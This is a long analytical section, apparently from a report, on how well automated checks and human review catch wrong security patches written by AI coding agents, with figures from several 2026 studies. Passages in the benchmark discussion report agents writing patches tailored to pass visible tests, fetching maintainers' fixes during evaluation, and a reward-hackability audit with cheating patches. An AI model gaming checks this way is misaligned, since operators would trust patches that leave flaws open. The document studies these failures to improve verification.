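A patch must also preserve the program's ordinary behaviour. Testers can check this directly by running many harmless inputs through the patched program and a trusted version, then comparing the results. Shen and colleagues compare the patched program's final output with that of a correctly fixed version. They run the fixed version three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies.

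When nobody has fixed the flaw yet, the best available reference for checking a patch is the vulnerable program itself. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) starts from the idea that a patch should change what happens on the attack and nothing else. In one of its examples, OpenSC, a library for smart cards, converted a name into a number and used that number as a position in a list without checking that it was in bounds. An incorrect patch accidentally reversed the test for a successful conversion, so the program rejected every valid name. This stopped the attack because the program never reached the list. The patch also compiled and passed the project's tests, but trying one valid name on both programs is enough to expose the error, since the vulnerable program creates a file for that name and the patched one rejects it.

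A difference like this is solid evidence that behaviour changed, but the change may be intentional. For example, the developers' fix for another OpenSC flaw also changed how the program handled errors that had never caused a crash. In Sarker and Lahiri's test on memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, with Claude Opus 4.6 generating the inputs, the comparison flagged 64% of the wrong patches and 18% of the correct ones. Running the same inputs and watching only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. The wrong patches were human fixes with small, deliberate alterations, so an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

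This method fails on the mruby flaw. When the first argument is a real array, the vulnerable program gives a wrong answer without crashing. The agent's guard preserves that answer, so it matches the reference, while the correct fix changes the answer and would raise an alarm. A pipeline that automatically rejected every difference would reject the correct fix but not the bad patch.

Comparisons also depend on building both versions the same way. Runtime Verification, a software testing and verification company, compared code from the Linux kernel with a rewrite in Rust. Its fuzzer found a difference that disappeared when the engineers compiled the original code with the kernel's own settings.

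### Checks that need a human fix first

Two of the strongest checks in the table, comparison with a correctly fixed version and the maintainers' tests for that fix, are available only after people have repaired the flaw. Benchmarks can use both because they are built from old flaws. Le and colleagues take the tests from the change that fixed each flaw and leave out flaws whose fix came without any. They warn that such tests can be incomplete or too narrow. For example, tests based on the 2016 plexus-utils fix could easily have accepted a patch with the same gap.

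A vendor's benchmark score may show how often the agent writes a correct patch, but the benchmark used evidence that the product won't have when it patches a new flaw. Some patches that the benchmark marked wrong would pass the product's own checks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting results with and without that evidence separately. It lists four substitutes for the missing evidence: explicit contracts for what the code must do, tests derived from requirements, existing behaviour that must not change, and review by a maintainer.

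An agent can write some of these substitutes. In *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents study the vulnerability report and the code before anyone writes a patch, and list which inputs the program must block and which it must still accept. Each entry becomes a test. For the PHP flaw, a list that included a call like `range(9.9, '0')` would catch the defensive patch. Shi and colleagues don't treat passing every test as sufficient, because the system wrote the list.

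Model-written tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 105 of them against patches known to be correct for ordinary bug-fixing tasks, and 65 failed. The researchers could throw those tests away because they had the correct patches. A tool patching a new flaw would have to guess whether a failure came from the patch or the test.

### A second model as judge

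A model can review a patch without running it, as a colleague would. It might find that adding a guard to mruby's virtual machine leaves the compiler unchanged, even if no test reaches that code. CodeMender does this kind of review when it compares the old and new code.

The evidence on how far to trust a model's verdict is mixed. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, a model judge agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared agents' Linux kernel patches with the developers' own. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a model read new tests and predicted which would accept the correct patch and reject a cheating one. Running the tests gave a clear answer on 61 of its positive predictions, and only 31 were right. The tasks differ, but both models judged code they hadn't run, and a buyer can't assume that a vendor's judge performs as well as the first.

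Two design choices probably help when a model reviews a patch. Shi and colleagues give the reviewing model the diagnosis, the test results and the change, but hide the reasoning of the model that wrote the patch, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't mislead it. Sarker and Lahiri require the model to name a specific input and the path it takes through the old and new code. They noticed, without measuring it formally, that the model reported far more false regressions when they dropped this requirement. The pipeline can also run the code on the named input to check whether the model was right.

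### Proof

A proof covers all the inputs in its scope, unlike the checks described so far, which try examples or rely on an opinion. In bounded model checking, a tool turns the program and a required property into a logical formula, and a solver searches for any input that breaks the property. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) contrasts this with sanitizers, which detect errors only on the paths that a test runs. The method is called "bounded" because the tool follows loops only up to a set number of repetitions.

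The image library from the first section set aside 768 bytes for a palette, so the property might be that the copy never writes past those bytes. On the original code, the solver would quickly find a counterexample, such as a file declaring 257 colours. With the check `count > 256` in place, it would find none. It would also find none with `count >= 256`, because that patch is equally safe for memory, even though it wrongly rejects pictures with a full palette. The property doesn't cover those pictures, so someone would have to add a second one, that the library accepts a valid file with 256 colours.

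Most of the difficulty lies in stating what the code should do. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied open-source C and Rust projects that use bounded model checking. They found mistakes in the properties being checked, along with heavy use of execution limits and simplified stand-ins for the surrounding system. A passing result in such a project may cover much less than a reader would assume.

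Some proofs have no loop limit. The lean-zip library comes with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Who Watches the Watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which a Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing attempts against the library. The agent found no memory flaws in the proved code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that the proof relied on without verifying.

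Models are making proofs easier to write. *KVerus* (2026) reports that its tool completed 51% of proof tasks drawn from whole Rust projects, and Lean (2026) quotes an engineer on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptography library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A proof checker can verify the result mechanically, so it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Deciding what to prove is harder to automate. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a patch to a workflow that handled transfers. An early draft issued refunds automatically, which the system's owner said was unacceptable. No formal tool could have discovered that rule, because it existed only in the organisation. A later version eliminated every failure found in the original formal model, but one protection still depended on an assumption that nobody had tested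 in the sandbox.

### Choosing among several patches

A pipeline can also ask several agents for a patch and pick the best one. Team Atlanta, whose system won the AIxCC contest, tested this on 63 flaws from the contest's final, using ten combinations of agent and model that were current as of February 2026 (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). The team kept only patches that passed the build, the tests and the PoC rerun. GPT-5.3 Codex, running in GitHub's Copilot, then chose among them. It was told only that the patches had passed these checks and might still be wrong.

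The team tried between three and ten candidates. The selected patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent, and on average three candidates gave the best result. One trial with eight produced one more correct patch, but each extra candidate adds cost, so the team considers three the best number in practice. Each agent ran only once per flaw, so the exact number could change in a repeat. Selection probably works because it compares patches side by side. A patch full of redundant checks may look reasonable alone but clumsy beside one that corrects the cause in a single line.

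Comparing candidate patches doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them share. For a flaw based on the network tool Wireshark, many of Team Atlanta's agents measured a buffer using a length that the attacker controls. For a variant of the Log4j flaw, many agents allowed a short list of protocols when the right fix was to turn the feature off. Using different agents reduces the risk of shared mistakes. In *PatchIsland* (2026), most agents produced no new successful patches after five runs, while a mixture of agents repaired more flaws than any single agent run repeatedly. Two of the weaker agents together fixed three flaws that the two strongest had missed.

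*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) merges fragments shared by several candidate patches into a new patch. It ignores test results, on the grounds that a selector that relies on tests will miss the same faults the tests miss. The merged patch may differ from every patch the agents submitted, so a security pipeline would still have to run all its checks on it.

Choosing among several candidates improves the odds of getting a correct patch, but Team Atlanta's selector had to pick one even if all of them were wrong. An operator could make better use of disagreement by having a person review the patch whenever the candidates would behave differently on some input.

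### What a pipeline can certify

For a typical memory flaw, a careful pipeline in late 2026 can establish that the patched code builds, that the PoC works without the patch and fails with it, that a search for variants found nothing, and that the project's own tests pass. It can also list the harmless inputs on which behaviour changed. For a small function, it may be able to prove a narrow safety property. These results cover only the inputs that somebody tried or the properties that somebody wrote down, and nobody can yet turn them into a general guarantee that the root cause is gone and everything else works as intended. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) similarly advises developers that verification makes a good fix more likely but does not guarantee one.

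Even with a correct reference fix, the checks miss some bad patches. When Shen and colleagues read patches to C and C++ code that had passed every check in their benchmark, they found that about 7% of those from two leading systems left part of the root cause in place. Checks on a patch for a new flaw rely on weaker evidence than the benchmark had, so they will probably miss more.

In approval mode, a reviewer can still catch a wrong patch that passes the checks, but under enforcement every such patch takes effect. A better model will write fewer wrong patches, but the operator still can't tell which ones they are. Letting the agent retry until a patch passes doesn't solve this either, because the new patch may be better or may merely pass the checks. A canary rollout may reveal a patch that visibly breaks something, but a patch that leaves the vulnerability open will look healthy until someone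 attacks it.

The safe limit for automatic application therefore depends on how fully the checks can test whether a given patch is correct. If the printing company switches off the palette format, software can confirm that the setting is off and that the proof-of-concept exploit fails, and the company knows in advance which customers will get an error. But whether a patch to the rules about who may read whose photos is correct depends on what the company promised its customers. Unless someone has written those promises in a form a machine can test, a pipeline can pass the patch without checking whether it keeps them.

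## How often patches that pass the checks are still wrong

Researchers measure how many wrong patches pass the automated checks by having agents patch old flaws again and comparing the results with what the real fix achieved. Three groups did this in 2026 and found that between 20% and 40% of the best agents' patches that passed the weaker checks were wrong. A fourth study, by the password-manager company 1Password, reported that more than half of all patches left the flaw open or added a new one, but other security researchers criticized its methods.

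### 630 patches read by hand

In early 2026, Team Atlanta tested ten agent setups on the 63 AIxCC flaws, which come from 24 open-source projects. Each agent received the code, the crashing input and the crash log, ran with its default settings, and had three attempts per flaw to produce a patch that passed the build, the tests and the PoC rerun. Human reviewers then read all 630 results and cross-checked 456 of them.

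The best configurations fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36. Depending on the configuration, about 60% to 80% of the patches that passed every automated check were correct. If 45 correct fixes are 80% of those that passed, roughly 56 passed, so applying them all automatically would have put about 11 wrong patches into service. Each configuration ran only once, so a lead of two or three patches means little. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program. GitHub's Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex did slightly better than OpenAI's own Codex program running the same model.

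All 145 wrong patches that passed the checks came from 34 of the flaws, and the other 29 had none. An average of 20% can therefore combine a large group of flaws where the checks are reliable with a smaller group where several agents fail on the same flaw.

Team Atlanta sorted the 145 patches by type of error. Some had more than one, so the counts add up to 155.

| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
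| Normal behaviour changed or broken | 55 | The agent added a correct check for a missing value, and also an early exit that skipped later steps |
| Symptom patched, root cause left | 38 | The agent enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that overran it by one |
| Right defect, guard too weak | 28 | The new size limit still allowed huge memory allocations |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | The agent kept trusting a length that the attacker controls |
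| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | The agent allowed a short list of protocols where the feature had to be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

Users may complain about the 55 patches that changed normal behaviour. The next four rows contain 96 entries, and most of those errors leave an attacker some way in without legitimate users noticing.

With newer models, Shen and colleagues found that the most common error was the symptom patch, which only adds a local guard near the place named in the crash report. Among patches that stopped the PoC but failed stricter tests, symptom patches made up 41 of 81 by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 47 of 87 by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex resized one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same malformed values into different arrays.

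Agents also made subtler mistakes. In the 3-D model library Assimp, a loop could skip a face of a model without advancing the loop's counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces the function returned. In the network tool nDPI, the contest system Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

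Patches that rejected too many legitimate inputs were less common, because agents usually wrote checks that were too narrow. In Team Atlanta's results, altered behaviour was the most common problem. The difference is probably due partly to the choice of flaws. Shen and colleagues deliberately picked flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, and agents are more likely to patch only the symptom of these.

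### Harder flaws and stricter tests

The benchmark PatchBench (September 2026) contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each, the developers had fixed the flaw in a function that does not appear in the crash report, so an agent can't find the defect just by reading the report. The researchers also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a fix the model remembered would no longer fit. They prepared a reference patch for every task by hand.

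Eleven agents tried the tasks without web access and with a budget of $5 per task, except for Atlantis, Team Atlanta's contest system, which runs four groups of components at once and had $20 per task. A task counted as solved only if the patch also blocked variants of the PoC, gave the same output as the reference patch on harmless inputs, and passed the project's unit tests. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for six of the agents.

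| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC, of 213 | Solved | Wrong among those that stopped the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 126 | 39% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 121 | 42% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 196 | 103 | 47% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 154 | 91 | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 205 | 90 | 56% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 99 | 63 | 36% |

The top three agents, including the open-source OpenHands running GPT-5.6 Sol, each stopped more than 97% of the PoCs but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. All eleven agents failed the same 67 tasks. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

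RoboDuck, a contest system from the company Theori, solved the fewest tasks, but of its patches that stopped the PoC, a smaller share were wrong than for any other system. The difference from Codex is small enough to be chance, and RoboDuck may have answered the easier tasks. But its design lets the model end a run when it isn't confident, which is useful in a system that applies patches automatically, though it doesn't raise the score on a leaderboard that counts only solved tasks.

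The 39% for Codex is too high for an operator who also runs the project's tests, because these patches had to pass only the PoC. But it leaves out the roughly 7% of fully validated patches that fixed only part of the root cause. Counting those as wrong raises the share to about 43%.

Comparing outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Without this comparison, the agents' average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that all of them were wrong.

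Le and colleagues graded patches with the tests that maintainers had written for their own fixes. Their set, from October 2026, has 112 past bugs from 84 projects: 62 in Go, 25 in C and C++, and 25 in Rust. They ran the open-source agent OpenCode with each of three Claude models. The agent got the bug report and the build instructions but not the PoC.

| Model | Stopped the PoC, of 112 | Of those, failed the maintainers' tests | Share |
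|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 41 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 | 33% |

The projects' existing tests did little to distinguish these patches. Each model's patches passed them on 95% to 97% of the bugs, and the oldest model had the highest rate. However, a patch that fails a maintainers' test can still be secure, because the test may require an exact output the maintainers happened to choose. The 33% includes some such patches, so it measures disagreement with the maintainers more than remaining vulnerabilities.

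### The dispute over 1Password's figures

1Password launched its research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, on 6 August 2026 with a much less encouraging result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on six flaws. They chose flaws whose real fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. All six had become public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so that the models had probably never seen the fixes. One was "Copy Fail", a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user gain administrator privileges. The others were in Chrome, the Exim mail server, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

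OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for each combination of three ways of working (a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration) and nine prompts. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

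The company revised its summary on 26 October. According to the new text, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the remaining 6,080 patches divide as follows:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

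More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, both models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters before they reached an unsafe expression evaluator. The sound fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

The share of clean patches rose to 31% when the prompts contained only correct, vetted guidance, and fell to 15% when the prompts were wrong about the cause or the fix. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave a success rate of 47% for the same study. That is close to the first two groups combined, so it presumably includes patches that changed other behaviour.

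The August figure for good guidance is harder to explain. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the original paper reported 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The October text gives 31% and 15% and omits the earlier 65%. The 65% might have included fixes that altered other behaviour, but counting those should also have raised the wrong-guidance figure, which hardly changed. It seems more likely that the 65% came from a narrower group of prompts with fuller help. The 31% is the better figure to quote because it is the company's current one.

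Grading is the study's weakest point. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. The flyingpenguin post is openly hostile and attacks the company over unrelated matters, but its main evidence comes from the paper. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

The graders also judged patches against the maintainers' fix. For Copy Fail, that fix contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel developers corrected one commit later. The same error was in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches, and the graders caught 24 of these 248. For the Chrome flaw, they passed many patches that had only moved the vulnerability to another place in the code. Correcting these grading mistakes would lower the 26.0% figure. The other disagreements between graders and people could raise or lower it.

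Trail of Bits, a security company, replied on 15 September with a post titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Hussain (2026) endorsed the post in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Her own complaints about the benchmark paper's scholarship are that it claims there is very little prior work, omits an obvious predecessor from Meta, and describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". She asked for a correction or a retraction.

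1Password now acknowledges that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce. It kept the tools' default settings, capped the cost, and included some prompts with wrong guidance. All three choices are defensible, since developers do leave settings alone and real bug reports are sometimes mistaken. But the 26.0% average depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to include, so it predicts results only for a team whose bug reports are wrong about as often.

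Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme, run with OpenAI, in which its engineers find and fix flaws in open-source projects, 19 of them in the first week. A case study in the 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme. 1Password was using the paper to launch a research brand, and a striking failure rate attracts attention. Hussain and all three of the paper's authors also used to work at Trail of Bits.

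For someone choosing between approval and automatic application, the larger problem is that the 53.9% is a share of every patch the models wrote, including single attempts that nobody had tested. An operator would never apply a patch that failed its own checks, and the headline figures don't separate out the patches that would have passed. The 6,080 patches also cover only six flaws, and results varied widely between flaws, so a different six could have given a very different average.

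The comparison between good and bad guidance is more useful because the same graders assessed both groups. A wrong diagnosis roughly halved the clean fixes. Any pipeline that passes a scanner's explanation straight to the patching agent has that risk.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Flaws | Checks passed first | Grading | Wrong among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted, C and Java | Build, tests, PoC | People | About 20% to 40% |
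| Le and colleagues | 112 real, C/C++, Go and Rust | PoC | Maintainers' tests | 33% for the newest model |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 real but altered, C/C++ | PoC | PoC variants, outputs, unit tests | 39% for the top agent |
| 1Password | 6 real and complex | None in common | The two models under test | Not reported; 53.9% of all patches left or added a flaw |

Much of the spread comes from how the researchers chose their flaws. The AIxCC flaws were chosen for variety, while PatchBench and 1Password both filtered for difficulty. The kind of flaw also matters. Tim Jarrett of the code-scanning company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation easily patches SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, can often be exploited in several ways and may need a person to patch it.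 The C and C++ parts of these studies mostly cover memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, so they provide little evidence about mistakes in a company's rules for who may see which photos.

Giving an agent more information increases the number of patches that pass the checks more than the number that are right. Le and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.0. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, adding build and test instructions raised the number of patches that stopped the PoC from 18 to 23, but about 61% of those patches failed the maintainers' tests in both cases. On the 62 Go bugs, showing the agent a readable PoC raised the number of patches that stopped it from 43 to 59, but the number that also passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of passing patches that were wrong therefore rose from about 40% to about 49%. These are single runs on small samples, but the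 increase fits the oracle-reuse problem, since an agent that can see the test can write a patch specifically to pass it. Showing the agent the PoC is still worthwhile because it produced four more good patches.

Agents can also score well by recalling an existing fix or finding it. On SEC-bench, an older set of 300 public C and C++ flaws, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks. Shen and colleagues compared the structure of agents' patches on that set with that of the developers' own, ignoring comments and wording. About 25% were nearly identical, compared with 11% when the models had no agent tools and saw only the vulnerable code. A near-copy doesn't prove that the model remembered the fix, because some flaws, such as a missing bounds check, have few sensible repairs. Near-copies almost disappeared on PatchBench, which uses rewritten code.

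Le and colleagues observed agents finding the answer during a test. One agent with web search fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and followed it almost line by line, as a sensible developer would. Test setups can also count correct fixes as failures. One agent wrote a correct fix but added its own test to a file that the maintainers had also changed, which stopped the maintainers' test from loading. Such conflicts could affect up to about 32% of cases in a run unless the researchers restored the files first.

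Vendors' benchmark figures have the same weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking a vendor whether the score includes the maintainers' tests, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what build and test information the prompt included, and how the vendor counted timeouts. An operator should also ask how many patches passed the product's own checks and how many of those were wrong.

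### From 2025 to late 2026

Among patches that pass the checks, fewer of those from newer models are wrong. The fairest comparisons test different models on the same flaws with the same grading.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AIxCC flaws, read by people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 38% wrong | Best of early 2026: 20% wrong |
| Le and colleagues' bugs, in OpenCode | Claude Sonnet 4.0: 44% | Claude Opus 4.7: 33% |
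| PatchBench, in OpenHands | GPT-5: 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% |
| PatchBench, in OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 56% | Claude Opus 4.8: 48% |

Agents are also fixing more flaws. On the AIxCC flaws, the number fixed rose from 33 of 63 with the 2025 setup to about 45 in early 2026. Earlier results are hard to compare. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) cites an earlier Google system that fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's own collection, which is a different set of bugs.

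The design of the system around a model can also lower the rate. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2025 contest in which only 16% of the passing patches from Team Atlanta's system were wrong, against 38% for Claude Code. So a specialised system with 2025 models matched the best general-purpose agents of early 2026. But on PatchBench, the same system with newer models had a higher rate of wrong patches than Codex. The researchers partly blame rules written for weaker models, such as one that made a component confine every patch to a single function.

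For ordinary bugs, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents wrote from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR, an independent evaluator, cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would have. Rejection is also a broader judgement than finding a security error, because maintainers may turn down a correct patch that the project doesn't want.

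GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in these comparisons, and stronger ones have appeared since. If the trend has continued, current rates are lower than those in the tables, but nothing in the trend suggests that they are near zero. Quick checks can also be misleading. Judged by the PoC alone, Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to have solved 90% of the bugs in Le and colleagues' comparison, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests on 61%.

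### Estimating the rate on one's own code

An operator needs to know what share of the patches that pass its own checks are wrong. No published study can supply this number, because it depends on the operator's code, flaws, agent and checks together. It has a simple form. Let *c* be the share of the agent's patches that are correct before any checking, *m* the share of wrong patches that the checks miss, and *k* the share of correct patches that the checks accept. Then:

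wrong share = (1 − *c*) × *m* / [(1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* × *k*]

Suppose that 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and that the checks miss 40% of the wrong ones and accept 95% of the correct ones. Of every 1,000 patches, 120 wrong and 665 correct ones pass, so about 15% of the patches that pass are wrong. With the same checks, a better model that produces correct patches 85% of the time would reduce that to about 7%.

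Better checks can reduce the share of wrong patches as much as a better model can. The comparison of outputs that Sarker and Lahiri tested flagged 64% of wrong patches and 18% of correct ones. If it worked equally well on the patches that had passed everything else, 43 wrong and 545 correct ones would remain, and the wrong share would again be about 7%. It would also flag 120 correct patches, which would go to a person or back to the agent.

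An operator can measure the share directly on flaws that its developers have already fixed:

1. Collect past fixes, preferably for private code or from after the model's training data ends, and check that each one really removed the flaw.
2. Restore the code to its state just before each fix. Delete the later project history, hide the fix and its tests, and turn off web access.
3. Give the agent what it would have had on the day, including the original report with any mistakes in it.
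4. Run the whole pipeline with its production settings, and keep the patches that pass.
5. Run the hidden tests on those patches, then have two people read each one against the real fix. Record separately whether it leaves the flaw open or breaks something else.

Restoring the original report matters because a cleaned-up description would make the agent look better than it is. The maintainers' fix needs checking because it can be wrong, as Copy Fail showed. Shen and colleagues discarded past fixes that did not address the root cause.

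1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including automated validation. Most of the cost of testing is people's time, but the 65.9% agreement in 1Password's study is a reason not to save that time by letting models do all the grading. A small team can still run a useful test. One developer built *CVE-Bench*, which covers 20 real flaws and five models at three levels of information, and grades patches with tests derived from the maintainers' fixes.

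Small samples leave wide uncertainty. Suppose the photo-printing company tests the agent on 60 past flaws, its patches pass the checks on 48, and reviewers find 6 of those wrong. The measured error rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%. If reviewers had found no wrong patches among the 48, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 6%. This limit comes from a rule of thumb for zero errors, dividing three by the number of passing patches. By the same rule, the company would need about 300 passing patches with no errors to show a rate below 1%.

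Those patches must fix different flaws. Running the agent 20 times on the same flaw measures its consistency, but gives little evidence of how it will do on the next one. A company can't fairly pool every kind of flaw either, because 200 successes with missing bounds checks are almost no evidence of how the agent handles permission rules. Few organisations have fixed 300 flaws of any one kind. They can add public flaws from similar software, but the agent may have been trained on those fixes, in which case the estimated error rate will be too low.

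## What human review catches, misses and costs

In the photo-printing company's test, 48 patches passed every check, but 6 of them were wrong. In approval mode, an engineer reads all 48 before any of them merges. The engineer might catch all 6 wrong patches or none, might reject some good ones, and will spend time on the review. Researchers have measured agents' mistakes far more often than reviewers' mistakes, so most of the evidence on what the engineer adds is indirect.

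### People also ship bad fixes

Experienced programmers get fixes wrong quite often, even when colleagues review them. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for bugs that had already reached users of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong. Unfamiliarity with the code probably played a part. Developers who had never touched the affected files made 27% of the wrong fixes, and the reviewers usually didn't know the code well either.

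These figures are not directly comparable with the 20% to 40% found in studies of AI patches. Yin and colleagues could count only mistakes that somebody later noticed, which makes people look better than they are, while the researchers grading AI patches went looking for errors. The AI patches had also passed only automated checks, and the 2011 sample covered bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities.

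Human fixes for security flaws can fail in the same ways as agents' patches. The plexus-utils maintainers left a way around their own fix for more than nine years, and the kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error. A flyingpenguin post points to another case in the 1Password paper. The maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and their version let a client crash the server. The post counts zero clean human fixes out of two, which is a fair jab at the paper, but two fixes are far too few to estimate a rate.

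Few researchers have given people and models the same flaws and graded both in the same way. The 1Password study had no human group. According to flyingpenguin, its only comparison is the researchers' impression that developers have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance. Until better comparisons exist, an organisation can find its own baseline by counting how many of its last hundred security fixes needed a second fix. That baseline is a fairer standard for an agent than zero errors, which the organisation's own staff would also fail to meet.

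### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. People are most tempted to skip checking when the machine is usually right, because checking then seems like wasted effort.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how one unchecked suggestion could spread through a review system made of several agents. One agent links a small change in the user interface to an unrelated issue. The developer sees a detailed, confidently worded description and approves it without reading closely. Other agents then base their summary of the change on the wrong issue and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

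An incomplete security patch can be even more persuasive. Suppose the agent fixes the overflow for the photo-printing company's still pictures but not for its animated ones. Its pull request would contain a correct explanation of the overflow, a picture that used to crash the server, and passing tests. A reviewer who read this accurate evidence and then looked at the changed line would find nothing wrong, because the diff wouldn't include the code for animated pictures.

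Tim Jarrett of Veracode told CyberScoop that it was premature to let agents merge freely, but that people may not be able to review everything agents write. He expects that in 90% of cases the human check may amount to asking "did the cross check look good?", with people concentrating on the cases where something is still wrong. He would prefer this automated cross-check to come from a different tool than the one that wrote the code. This may be the best use of scarce reviewers, but it makes the decision effectively automatic for the 90%, so the organisation should apply the safeguards it would use if nobody were approving those patches.

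### Experiments on reviewers

Experiments so far have mostly found that reviewers spend more time on AI-written code, with little sign that they find more serious problems. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed code. The experimenters labelled only some of the code as written by a language model, to test how beliefs about its origin affected review. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

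Unrequested patches can also take up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in live code review from 17 October to 21 November 2024. When a reviewer left a comment, a model wrote a patch to address it. Reviews took longer in the group that saw these patches than in the group that didn't. Engineers said they felt responsible for checking the model's patch as well as their colleague's code. The team then ran a second trial, from 22 November to 18 December, in which the patches were collapsed by default and reviewers could choose to open them.

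Hiding the patch is reasonable when the developer who wrote the rest of the change will read it. When an agent wrote the entire pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read any of it.

Giving the reviewer an AI assistant doesn't obviously help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given reviews written by a language model found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They didn't save time or feel more confident, and the model's comments drew their attention to particular places in the code. The same paper cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments, but the pull requests took longer to close on average.

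None of these experiments measured how often a reviewer approves a security patch that passes the tests but is still wrong, which is the number an operator most needs. Team Atlanta's reviewers found 145 such patches, but they knew the flaws, were looking for errors, and had no queue of other work. Their results are closer to the best a reviewer could do than to what a busy reviewer would do.

### Hours of review for each bad patch stopped

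A reviewer's value depends largely on the share of wrong patches they stop and the time they spend on each patch. In the earlier example, 785 of an agent's 1,000 patches passed the checks, and 120 of those were wrong. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 785, stops half of the wrong ones and accepts all the good ones, the review takes about 390 hours and stops 60 wrong patches. That is about six and a half hours of review for each wrong patch stopped. The share of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 15% to about 8%.

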